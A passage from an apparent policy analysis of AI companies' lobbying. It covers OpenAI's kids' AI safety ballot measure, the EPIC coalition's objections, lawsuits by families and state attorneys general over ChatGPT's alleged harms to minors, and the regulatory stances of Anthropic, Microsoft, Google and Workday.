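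But OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill the year before, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and Newsom had vetoed it. In March 2026 the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition asking OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure, saying the measure's protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. If EPIC is right, OpenAI's position on children resembled the laboratories' position on frontier models, in that it would accept duties it could plan for but not open-ended liability.

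The lawsuits continued anyway. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. Hashim and Irwin report that the attorneys general relied on consumer-protection law.

There is less evidence about the other companies. Anthropic has no clear public position on rules for hiring or credit tools. Microsoft and Google supported some rules on high-risk uses in Europe while trying to avoid duties on their models, so their support is weak evidence of how much they worried about discrimination. Workday has supported impact assessments for hiring software, but it doesn't build frontier models, so supporting a frontier law would not burden it.
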